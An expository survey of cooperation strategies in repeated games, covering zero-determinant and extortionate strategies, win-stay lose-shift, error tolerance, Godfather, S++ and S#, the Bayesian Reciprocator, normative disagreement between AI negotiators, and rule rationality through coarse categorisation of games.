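In a long match, tit for tat makes the two players' average payoffs equal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that this is a special case of a more general result. They considered strategies that depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the possible outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0).

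Some of these lists force a linear relation between the players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson call them zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that vanishes in their proof. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) uses a lemma that shows more directly why they work. Over a long match, a player must switch from defecting to cooperating as often as from cooperating to defecting, give or take one. Tit for tat makes the first switch only after DC and the second only after CD. DC and CD must therefore occur equally often, so both players get T equally often, and their average payoffs are equal for any values of T, R, P and S.

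Ueda proved that tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy if and only if the game is an exact potential game, the same class of games in which Duersch and colleagues found it unbeatable. In these games tit for tat equalises the players' average payoffs, so it can never come out ahead on average.

Other zero-determinant strategies are less fair. An extortionate strategy ensures that the player's average score exceeds P by some multiple of the amount by which the opponent's does. For the usual payoffs and a multiple of 3, Press and Dyson give the list (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 1.91 points a round against the extortioner's 3.73. These exceed P=1 by 0.91 and 2.73. An opponent that adapts only to raise its own score will end up cooperating and raising the extortioner's score as well.

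The list works only for the payoffs it was designed for. By the same counting argument as before, it forces

7v(DC) = 4v(CC) + 13v(CD),

where v is the share of rounds with each outcome. This equation contains no payoffs and holds in any game with two actions, but what it means for the players' scores depends on the table. Suppose P rises from 1 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, so that the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The opponent's average becomes 2 − v(CC)/7 − 5v(CD)/7, so no reply earns more than 2. A constant cooperator still gets 1.91 but could now get 2 by always defecting. If the opponent does that, the extortioner soon stops cooperating as well and also gets 2.

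In the stag hunt, the extortionate list earns less than constant cooperation, even against someone who always cooperates. It makes the player defect in 4 rounds out of 11 and average 3.64, whereas cooperating every time would have earned 4. A player who knows the new payoffs can work out a new extortionate list for any prisoner's dilemma, but tit for tat keeps payoffs equal without adjustment.

Extortion also depends on the opponent giving in. Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who understands the strategy may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, even though refusing lowers both players' payoffs. Two extortioners playing each other end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after mutual defection. According to *The Art of War*, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, although they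 can succeed if players can identify their opponents' types. When Knight and colleagues added a set of these strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, one of the generous ones came first, but the others were scattered through the ranking.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Another simple rule, known as win-stay, lose-shift or Pavlov, is to repeat the last move if it went well and change it if it went badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, T and R count as going well, and P and S as going badly. The player therefore cooperates after a round in which both made the same move and defects otherwise, which gives the list (1, 0, 0, 1). The rule did unexpectedly well in the evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993).

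The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it keeps going back to cooperating with defectors. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates and gets S, switches to defection and gets P, and then switches back. The defector gets T and P in alternate rounds, an average of (T + P)/2. In a population that uses win-stay, lose-shift, a constant defector does worse than everyone else only if R is greater than (T + P)/2.

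The condition R > (T + P)/2 is easier to interpret in a donation game, where each player can give up c to give the other b, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The condition becomes b − c > b/2, or b > 2c, which means that cooperating must give the other player more than twice what the cooperator gives up. Against tit for tat, by contrast, a constant defector soon gets only P per round, which is less than R whenever b > c.

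| Game | R | Defector's average against win-stay, lose-shift | Defector's long-run average against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Donation game, b=3, c=1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Donation game, b=1.5, c=1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, the two sides of the condition are equal, so a small change in T, R or P determines whether win-stay, lose-shift can resist defectors. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* simulates all 16 deterministic rules that remember one round, on both sides of the threshold. When cooperating reduced a player's own payoff by less than a critical amount, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common rule, with a 26.0% share against 10.9% for constant defection. Above that amount, win-stay, lose-shift could no longer resist defectors.

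Win-stay, lose-shift is also easy to beat. In the prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector outscores it by an average of 2.5 points per round, and the total gap grows without limit. A practical advantage over tit for tat is that a player can follow it without seeing the opponent's move. But the player has to know which payoffs count as good. Adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change the game strategically, but a player who still treated anything above 2 as a win would never switch moves again. With three or more actions, the rule must also specify which one to shift to.

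### What errors do

So far, players have always made the move they intended. Now suppose two players following the same rule are cooperating and one defects by mistake.

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | D, C | D, D follows from D, C |
| One round later | C, D | D, D |
| Two rounds later | D, C | C, C |
| Three rounds later | C, D | C, C |

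In both pairs, one player defects by mistake while the other cooperates. Tit-for-tat players then copy each other's last moves and take turns defecting until there is another mistake. In the prisoner's dilemma, this cuts their average from 3 to 2.5, but in chicken their average stays the same. With win-stay, lose-shift, the player who defected got T and defects again, while the other got S and switches to defection. Both then get P and go back to cooperating.

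Further mistakes can push two tit-for-tat players into mutual defection or back into cooperation. If both players are equally likely to make errors and the match is long enough, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the errors are. Each player then averages (T + R + P + S)/4, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin. This average is 2.25 in all three games used here. The loss compared with steady cooperation is greatest in the stag hunt, where steady cooperation earns 4.

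Errors do less damage to tit for tat's protection against exploitation. The opponent's total lead is no longer strictly limited, because a constant defector's lead grows by 5 points each time tit for tat cooperates by mistake. But if tit for tat makes the wrong move 1% of the time, the two players' average scores in the prisoner's dilemma can differ by no more than about 0.05 points a round. Rare errors also have little effect on the relation that an extortionate strategy enforces, since they barely change its four probabilities.

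A common remedy for tit for tat is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat cooperates after a defection with probability g, which ends the feuds but makes defecting more tempting. In a long match with the usual payoffs, a player who defects once gains T − R = 2 points at once, then loses R − S = 3 points in the next round if the opponent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Defecting brings no net gain on average as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one-third. If R were 4 instead of 3, the limit would be three-quarters. Unlike plain tit for tat, the generous version therefore needs a value of g that suits the game's payoffs.

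Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from errors, but defectors can still exploit it. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports that, with the usual payoffs and a 0.1% chance of error in each move, win-stay, lose-shift earns an average of 2.995 against itself, while a player who almost always defects earns 2.999 against it. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that, with rare errors and a high enough ratio of benefit to cost, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if players move at the same time. If they take turns, no cooperative rule with a one-round memory is evolutionarily stable, and those that form an equilibrium have to randomise after mutual defection.

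Knight and colleagues also re-ran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of error on each move. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking rose to the top. Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would probably have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

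## Conditional strategies that can be applied to any game

Tit for tat requires that both players have the same moves, since otherwise there is nothing to copy, and that one of those moves counts as cooperating. The payoff tables used so far meet both conditions because their rows and columns are labelled "cooperate" and "defect", but few situations outside textbooks come with such labels.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) gives an example from auctions, where the law forbids bidders to make agreements. Two bidders compete every day for items A and B, each worth $4 to either of them. Bidding starts at $1 and stops at $3. A bidder with no rival for an item gets it for $1, a profit of $3. If both want the same item, it goes to one of them at random for $3, an average profit of $0.50 each. If one bids only for A and the other only for B, each makes $3. If one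 bids for both items while the other still bids for only one, the first makes an average of $3.50 and the second $0.50. If both bid for both items, each makes an average of $1.

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates by bidding only for A and the other by bidding only for B. If one player copied the other's cooperative bid exactly, both would compete for the same item.

A conditional strategy for games in general cannot rely on labels. It needs a target outcome, a test of whether the other player is helping to reach it, and a response if they aren't.

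### Computing a target and enforcing it

Littman and Stone first proposed a strategy called Godfather. It calculates each player's security level, the highest average payoff that player can guarantee whatever the other does. It then looks for a pair of actions that would give both players more than their security levels, and starts by playing its own action from the pair. It repeats that action after every round in which the other player played the other action in the pair. After any other round, it plays whatever limits the other player to their security level.

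In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, the target is mutual cooperation and the punishment is defection, so Godfather behaves exactly like tit for tat. In the auction, it bids for its own item as long as the other bidder leaves that item alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no outcome that gives both players more than the zero they can each secure, so Godfather has no target.

Littman and Stone matched Godfather with two simple learning programs that estimated the value of each action from experience, only one of which could take its own previous move into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather averaged 2.95 points a round against the learner with memory but 1.38 against the one without. A threat has little effect on a player who can't connect the punishment with what they did. In a version of chicken, Godfather earned 2.95 and 2.85 against the two learners, but a strategy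 called Bully, which never swerved, earned about 3.37 against each.

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the idea into a method for finding an equilibrium of any repeated game with two players. "Polynomial-time" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The method relies on the folk theorem, by which very patient players can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs above their security levels. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended it to games in which each round is itself a series of moves. Their version goes as follows:

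1. Find each player's security level, by treating the other player as an enemy whose only aim is to keep that player's payoff down.
2. Find the pairs of average payoffs that the two players could reach together. They can reach intermediate pairs by alternating between outcomes from round to round.
3. Among these, pick the pair that makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels as large as possible. This is the egalitarian point.
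4. Play the sequence of moves that produces it.
5. If the other player departs from the sequence, switch to the strategy that holds them to their security level.

If no pair gives both players a worthwhile gain, both play defensively. None of these steps uses the names of the actions, and the players can have different numbers of actions.

The method assumes that players care only about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds. A single profitable departure doesn't change that average, but lasting punishment lowers it. Players who discount the future may find the departure worthwhile. In their survey *Repeated games for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Burkov and Chaib-draa add that an efficient method for more than two players is unlikely to exist. With three players, even working out how low two of them can force the third's payoff is computationally hard. In *The Truth Behind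 the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) show that an approximate equilibrium can still be found in polynomial time if public-key encryption is possible and the players are efficient programs with a memory.

### Switching between strategies

Godfather keeps the same target and the same threat however the other player behaves. To see how much this matters, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (*Cooperating with Machines*, 2018) ran 25 algorithms against each other in 144 types of repeated game with two players and two actions each. These types cover every way two players can rank four outcomes without ties.

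The algorithms were ranked on six measures: average payoff, how often an algorithm earned the best score, its worst-case score, its survival in a population where successful algorithms spread, and its results in two kinds of group tournament. Each measure had a separate ranking for matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, for 18 rankings in all.

| Algorithm | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
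|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Bully | 4.8 | 1 and 20 |
| Generous version of Godfather | 15.3 | 8 and 23 |
| EXP3 (low regret) | 17.2 | 6 and 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 | 9 and 25 |
| Random moves | 24.4 | 23 and 25 |

The generous version of Godfather ranked between 8th and 11th in the shortest matches and between 20th and 23rd in the longest. Crandall and colleagues attribute this drop to its failure to adapt to its partner, which is a greater disadvantage in longer matches. As in Axelrod's tournaments, the ranking depends on who else took part. Many of the entrants were learning programs, and Bully's high average rank suggests that a good number of them yielded to pressure.

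S++ begins by computing a set of "experts" from the payoff table. Each expert is a complete strategy or learning rule. Some of them aim at a fair outcome, some try to bully the other player, and some look for a best reply. Each has a potential, the highest payoff it could hope to achieve. S++ also keeps an aspiration level α, the payoff per round that it currently takes to be achievable. It discards any expert whose potential is below α, follows one of the rest for m rounds, and then updates α:

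new α = λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R̄,

where R̄ is the average payoff over those m rounds and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration changes.

For example, suppose λᵐ = 0.9 and the aspiration is 4 in the usual prisoner's dilemma. An expert that aims at mutual cooperation has a potential of 3, so S++ won't consider it yet and instead tries to exploit the other player. If each attempt results in mutual defection, which gives 1 point a round, the aspiration falls to 3.7, then 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. After this fourth failed attempt, the aspiration is below 3, so S++ can consider the cooperative expert.

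S++ behaves the same way in chicken. When it plays a copy of itself, it first tries to bully and then settles for sharing. Against Bully it learns to swerve, and against one of the weaker learning programs it never stops bullying. It plays well against a wide range of opponents, but it cooperates only with those it can't exploit.

S++ did not reliably establish cooperation with people, although it cooperated with them about as much as people did with each other in the same experiments. Crandall and colleagues suspected that the lack of communication was the reason, because people often use cheap talk (non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs) to agree on what to aim for. They therefore built S#, which extends S++ by prioritizing experts that fit the plan its partner last proposed and by sending messages, such as proposals and threats, that describe what its current expert is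 doing.

In the last of three experiments, 66 volunteers played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game over a computer link, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Letting players send messages from a fixed list of 19 doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which nearly always lowered their own payoff, and many also did not do what they had said they would. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had avoided both mistakes.

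The experiments with people covered only five games in total, compared with 144 for play between algorithms. They still suggest that a general strategy needs, among other things, a way to settle on a target, which a payoff table alone may not provide.

### Valuing the payoffs of those who do the same

A different approach is to give a player a general attitude to other people's payoffs and let the right move in each game follow from it. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, do this with a model they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. Player i chooses the action with the highest value of

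Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ BᵢⱼRⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the player's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, the sum runs over all the other players, and Bᵢⱼ is how strongly i believes that j has the same utility function as i. If the belief is 0, the player is purely selfish towards j. If it is 1, the player cares about j's payoff as much as its own.

Suppose the player can give up 1 so that someone else gets 3. Giving changes the player's utility by 3B − 1, so it gives if its belief B is above 1/3. If it has to give up 2 instead, the change is 3B − 2, so B has to be above 2/3. With a starting belief of 1/2, the player gives in the first game and keeps in the second. It uses the same rule in both games and doesn't need either action to be labeled.

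The player learns j's utility function by Bayes' rule. After seeing j act, it multiplies the probability of each possible function by the probability that someone with that function would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If ε is the chance of a slip, the action that best fits the utility function has probability 1 − ε, and each of the others has probability ε divided by the number of actions.

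Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' main simulations also include a selfish player, who counts only its own payoff, and an altruist, who always counts everyone's payoff equally. A Reciprocator starts with a probability of 1/2 that the other player is also a Reciprocator and 1/4 for each of the other two types. The next table shows what Bob, a Reciprocator, should believe about Alice after she makes one decision, if a gift is worth 3 to Bob and ε is 0.025.

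| Alice's decision | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives at cost 1 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Keeps at cost 1 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Keeps at cost 2 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gives at cost 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

If Alice keeps instead of giving, she destroys Bob's trust when giving would have lowered her payoff only a little. She increases his trust when giving would have lowered it a lot, because a Reciprocator who didn't yet know Bob would also have kept in that case. The model avoids the labelling problem this way, since the payoffs determine whether the same act counts for or against Alice.

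The last row shows a less attractive result. Alice has been more generous than a Reciprocator would be, so Bob concludes that she is an altruist and stops caring about her payoff. With B at 0.02, he wouldn't give up even 1 to give her 3. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the model a parochial cooperator because it values only the welfare of its own type.

Bob also has to allow for what Alice thinks of him. If he has just refused her a gift he could have given at little loss to himself, a Reciprocator in her place would refuse him too, so her refusal is poor evidence that she is selfish. The model avoids an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that both players know what they have both seen. Bob takes Alice to believe what an outsider would believe after seeing exactly those events.

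To test the model across many games, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote the Game Generator, which creates a new decision each time. It draws two or three players, a number of options, and a cost and a benefit for each option. The deciding player can always do nothing. The options are unnamed and in random order, so tit for tat can't be used.

Populations of ten players then evolved as players tended to copy the types that earned the most. With a 2.5% chance of slips, selfish players did best when each pair met only once or twice, and the Reciprocator was the most common type when they met three or more times. With nine meetings, the Reciprocator stayed ahead of selfish players until the rate of slips reached about 30%.

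The model also works without repeated meetings if players can watch each other. When each pair met only once and the others could see what happened, the Reciprocator again took over, and cooperation survived even when players slipped more than 20% of the time. Cooperation was much more sensitive to mistakes in perception, and selfish players won once observers misread 7.5% of actions. Everyone sees a slip, so their beliefs still agree, but after a misperception two players have different evidence while each assumes that the other has seen the same thing.

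In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against older strategies, including tit for tat, its generous version, an extortionate strategy, and win-stay, lose-shift. Among the older strategies, win-stay, lose-shift did best when the players moved at the same time, and one called Forgiver did best when they took turns. The Reciprocator beat both with the same settings, over nearly the whole range of match lengths, error rates and benefit-to-cost ratios simulated. Cooperation among the older strategies broke down at error rates above 10%, while the Reciprocator could tolerate error rates two to three times as high.

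The Reciprocator has a large advantage in these results because its starting beliefs cover exactly the types of player in the simulation. This gives it the "grain of truth" that learning theorists find hard to guarantee. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the precise starting weight on its own type makes little difference, but they leave the problem of discovering unforeseen types to future work.

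The selfish players are also short-sighted, because they maximize their payoff in the current decision. A more patient selfish player might give whenever giving sacrifices little, wait until Bob's belief is near 1, and then keep when the stakes are high. At a belief of 0.95, Bob would give up as much as 2.85 for the other player to get 3. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a cheat loses trust after a few defections, but a few may be enough for the cheat to come out ahead if the stakes vary.

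### Payoffs in place of labels

A player can follow tit for tat without knowing what the other player wants. Godfather, S++ and the Bayesian Reciprocator don't need labels, but only because they use the other player's payoffs. Those payoffs must be known and, for some purposes, on a common scale.

The wire and orchard agents show why the scale matters. If both hand over their land, they get 3 tonnes and 3 orchards, compared with security levels of 1 and 1. Each gains 2, so mutual handover is the egalitarian point. Suppose the wire agent counts in half-tonnes instead. Its gain from mutual cooperation becomes 4 while its neighbour's is still 2, so the method selects a new target that evens out the gains. Under this target, the wire agent hands over its hillside in every round, while its neighbour keeps the mine in two rounds out of seven. The wire agent's average falls from 3 tonnes to 2.14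 because of a change of units.

Munoz de Cote and Littman mention another possible target, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. Doubling one player's payoffs doubles this product for every outcome, so the same outcome remains best. In this example, the solution is for both players to hand over their land, whatever units the payoffs are measured in.

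The Bayesian Reciprocator requires a comparison of the two players' payoffs because its formula adds them. A wire agent using it would hand over its hillside at a belief above 1/3 if an orchard counts as much as a tonne, but only at a belief above 2/3 if an orchard counts as much as half a tonne.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied only games with a single currency, but they consider players with different tastes. They intend two players to count as the same type if both value *other people's* payoffs in the same way, whatever each wants for themselves. On this reading, the wire agent and the orchard agent could recognise each other as Reciprocators. If players also compared personal preferences, then under the same formula they would cooperate only with those who have similar goals, which the paper links to in-groups and polarisation.

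Players may also lie about their payoffs. In the original units, suppose the wire agent persuades its neighbour that it could make 2 tonnes without cooperation, when it could really make only 1. This makes its security level look higher and its gain from cooperating look smaller. The egalitarian method then compensates it by letting it keep its land in a quarter of the rounds, while its neighbour hands over its own in every round. The lie raises the wire agent's average from 3 tonnes to 3.25.

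### When several outcomes are fair

Two players can compute different targets even when the payoffs are known and comparable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, where two people each choose a concert and would rather be together than apart. In a symmetric version, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2 if both choose Bach, the payoffs are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and both get 0 if they choose differently. The obvious solution is to pick the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each player 2.5 on average. Any standard that treats the players impartially recommends this.

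The agreement disappears when the game is asymmetric. Suppose the players now get 4 and 1 from Bach, and 2 each from Stravinsky. Neither can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to cheat. But there are several defensible ways to divide the rounds between the two concerts.

| Standard | Share of rounds at Bach | First player's average | Second player's average |
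|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | all | 4 | 1 |
| Largest product of payoffs | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal gains over security levels | 2/9 | 2.44 | 1.78 |
| Largest minimum payoff | none | 2 | 2 |

Stastny and colleagues point out that impartial standards rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial standard would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10, even though the second player would prefer them. Once such cases are excluded, the remaining disputes are normative disagreements, between principles that are each reasonable.

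Their definition of a norm has the same parts as Godfather: a set of policies that comply with it, a rule for detecting departures, and a punishment. Two players with different norms will therefore each see the other as breaking the rules. If the first insists on Bach and the second on Stravinsky, both get 0 in every round. They would do better to ignore each other and play for their security levels, which are 1.33 and 0.67.

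Stastny and colleagues consider companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and only find out afterwards whether the systems' norms match. In their experiments, learning algorithms that usually bring about cooperation failed in games where players could disagree about norms. One of these algorithms, similar to tit for tat, computes a cooperative policy from whatever standard of fairness its designer chooses and punishes departures from it. As a remedy, they tested norm-adaptive policies, which let a player switch between several acceptable norms in response to what the other does. If the two players' sets of norms overlap, they may find one they share.

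This raised the rate of cooperation considerably, but a flexible player can be exploited. If the first player will accept any row of the table, a second player who knows this does best by insisting on Stravinsky every time. Nobody can exploit a first player that accepts only Bach in this way, but both players get nothing if the second accepts only Stravinsky.

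## When it pays to treat different games alike

The strategies in the previous section compute a separate answer for each payoff table. A player can save that effort by sorting games into a few broad categories and making the same move in every game within a category. In some mixtures of games, this leaves every player better off, even though it ignores differences between games in the same category.

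### The best act and the best rule

The game theorist Robert Aumann argues that people mostly choose rules rather than single acts. His *Rule Rationality* (2017) defines act rationality as choosing the best act in each situation. Rule rationality means choosing the rule that does best on the whole for each kind of situation, even if it does badly in some cases.

One of Aumann's examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 marks and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The players are anonymous and meet only once. A responder who wants money should accept any offer above zero, but in a lecture for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Aumann described experiments in which students turned down 20 marks. He thinks that people follow a rule against letting others take advantage of them, and that pride and anger make them stick to it. The rule usually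 benefits them, because someone who accepts bad terms becomes known for it. People still follow it in an anonymous experiment, where it brings no benefit.

An obvious objection is that a better-informed player would keep the rule and make exceptions where it fails. For a player who faces only nature, this is hard to dispute. If case i comes up with probability pᵢ, and act a then yields u(a, i),

Σᵢ pᵢ maxₐ u(a, i) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ u(a, i).

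The left side is the average payoff from choosing the best act in each case, and the right side is the average payoff from the best single act for all cases. Aumann largely accepts the objection. He offers rule rationality as a description, not as advice, and says he would tell the student to take the 20 marks. He acknowledges that checking is sometimes more trouble than it's worth, such as when deciding whether a drive around the block is long enough to justify a seat belt.

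Rule rationality is also hard to test until someone specifies which cases a rule covers. For example, rejecting low offers is a good rule among people who will hear about it but a bad one among strangers who won't. If a theorist can pick the set of cases after seeing the behaviour, much odd behaviour will turn out to be best on average over some set.

The inequality above assumes that the cases stay the same whether or not the player makes exceptions. In a game, the cases may change because the other player can respond.

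### One move for two games

Suppose a share p of all encounters are stag hunts and the rest are prisoner's dilemmas. In both games R=4, P=2 and S=0, but T is 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who makes the same move in every encounter gets these average payoffs against another who does the same:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
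| Defect | 5 − 2p | 2 |

The entry 5 − 2p is the average temptation, 3p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating everywhere is an equilibrium if 4 is at least 5 − 2p, so p must be at least 1/2. Defecting everywhere is an equilibrium for any p.

Two players who can tell the games apart can cooperate in the stag hunts and defect in the prisoner's dilemmas, for an average payoff of 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. The next table compares the best equilibrium under each arrangement.

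| Share of stag hunts | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.49 | 2 | 2.98 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

When at least half the games are stag hunts, players who put both games in a single category can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas too. Below one-half, the temptation in the prisoner's dilemmas makes defection the better reply on average, so the players also stop cooperating in the stag hunts, where they could have cooperated had they treated the games separately. A tiny change in the mixture around one-half can therefore raise the best equilibrium payoff from 2 to 4.

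Putting the games in a single category also makes cooperation riskier. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the chance that the other player will cooperate must be at least 2/(1 + 2p), where p is the share of games that are stag hunts. When p is three-quarters, this threshold is 0.8, compared with 2/3 in a stag hunt on its own.

A stronger version of the objection about exceptions applies here. Suppose p = 0.75 and each player can secretly defect in the prisoner's dilemmas while still cooperating in the stag hunts.

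| | Other cooperates everywhere | Other makes exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate everywhere | 4 | 3 |
| Make exceptions | 4.25 | 3.5 |

Making exceptions is the dominant strategy, so both players get 3.5 when they could have had 4 by both following the rule. The choice between the rule and the exceptions is itself a prisoner's dilemma for every p below 1. If players can tell the games apart and nobody else can see whether they do, the gain from the rule disappears.

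### Rules that other players can see

In *Rule Rationality*, the economists Heller and Winter (2015) model players who can see each other's categories. Each player first chooses how to group the possible games. Both then observe these choices, chance picks a game, and each player makes one move for the whole group containing that game. A visible category can work as a commitment, because a player who wants to make exceptions has to adopt finer categories, and the other player will notice.

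The first example mixes a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt in equal shares, with R=9, P=1 and S=0 in both games, and T=9.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8.5 in the stag hunt. Players who choose a best reply in each game separately average at most 5. If both players put the two games in a single category, they can cooperate in both and get 9, with the understanding that both will defect if either chooses finer categories.

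The threat to defect is credible. Suppose one player cooperates only in the stag hunt, and the other knows this but still groups the games into a single category. The second player then averages 4.5 from cooperating and 4.75 from defecting, so defecting is the best reply.

The categories don't have to be fully visible either. A player who secretly makes exceptions gains 0.25 on average if the other player doesn't notice and loses 8.5 if the other does. Heller and Winter calculate that a 1 in 35 chance of being noticed is enough to deter such exceptions. The payoffs in this example favor cooperation. In the basic model with p = 0.6, exceptions gain 0.4 or lose 3.2, so the chance of being noticed has to be at least 1 in 9.

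In another example, ignoring the difference between two games removes the temptation to cheat. The games are equally likely, and in each, one player can either cooperate or cheat in one of two ways. If the partner trusts them, cooperating gives the player 9 in both games. The first way of cheating gives 10 in one game and 7 in the other, and the second does the reverse. A player who knows which game it is will cheat, so the partner doesn't trust them and each gets 1. A player who ignores the difference would average only 8.5 from either way of cheating, so they cooperate. The partner can see this and trusts them, and both get 9. This example has no equilibrium in which both players always distinguish the games.

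The best categories may also lie between the coarsest and the finest. Heller and Winter describe two traders who face three equally likely deals. The first is worth 5 to one trader and −1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth −5 to both. If both traders consider their own payoffs in each deal, they never trade. If they look only at the total, they accept the first two deals and refuse the third, earning an average of 4/3 each.

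These gains arise only when the players' interests partly conflict. If their payoffs always add up to the same amount, visible rules can't raise either player's average, and even a slight chance that the other player will miss a change of categories breaks any equilibrium that departs from best replies. If one outcome in each game is best for both players, they do better by telling the games apart and choosing that outcome every time.

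Heller and Winter also apply the model to Aumann's example, in which two players bargain over a dollar for either one round or two, with equal probability. A responder who knows there is only one round accepts even an offer of zero, while one who knows there are two rejects anything less than the whole dollar, because the responder makes the final offer. If neither player pays attention to the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they split the dollar equally in both cases and responders reject anything less than half, much as people do in experiments. But this equilibrium requires each player to observe perfectly whether the other is paying attention to the number of rounds. If a responder's attention might go unnoticed, the responder would pay attention, reject the equal split in the two-round game and take everything. This makes the equilibrium a fragile explanation for rejections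 between anonymous strangers.

Heller and Winter have in mind a slow process of cultural learning, rather than people deliberately choosing their categories. They suggest that conversation, past conduct and religious customs make categories visible. People may also fake a disposition, so how far a visible one can support cooperation is a wider question.

### Which categories survive

In *Categorization and Cooperation across Games*, LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd (2019) assume instead that players have no direct control over how they see the world. Their games all have R = 1/2, P = 0 and S = −1/2, and differ only in the temptation T, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The game is a stag hunt if T is below 1/2 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is above. Each player cooperates when T is below their own threshold t and defects when T is above it.

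When two players have different thresholds, the one with the higher threshold cooperates while the other defects in the games that fall between them. The cooperator gets −1/2 but would have got 0 by defecting, so a player never gains by having the higher threshold. A player gains by having the lower one only where the temptation is above 1/2, since the defector gets T instead of R. If players could adjust their thresholds freely, the equilibria would be those in which both share a threshold of 1/2 or less. These thresholds are also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group with any other threshold does worse than the rest of the population.

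Players who share a threshold t earn an average payoff of t/2. Equilibrium thresholds are at most 1/2, so they yield at most 1/4, which is also the best result for players who can tell all the games apart. Players don't cooperate in the prisoner's dilemmas at any equilibrium threshold.

A higher shared threshold can still persist if the players can't examine it. The average temptation below the threshold is t/2, which is less than R for any t below 1, so the whole category looks like a stag hunt. This is the same condition as in the basic model, and under it players could average up to 1/2.

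Whether they get there depends on how thresholds change. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd prove that if thresholds change through rare random mutations, the population spends nearly all its time at the lowest threshold available. The lower threshold has the advantage because, in a game that falls between two thresholds, cooperating averages 0 and defecting averages T/2 when the other player is equally likely to have either threshold.

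Imitation can do better. LiCalzi and Mühlenbernd simulated 50 players who met in random pairs to play random games. After each round, one player could look for someone who had earned more by making the opposite move in a game that the player put in the same category. The player then moved the threshold to that game's level of temptation. The results depended on who was allowed to imitate:

| Who may imitate | Average final threshold | Result |
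|---|---|---|
| Only cooperators whose partner defected | about 0 | defection everywhere |
| Everyone | 0.497 | cooperation in almost all the stag hunts |
| Those below the average for their category | 0.567 | cooperation also in about 13% of the prisoner's dilemmas |

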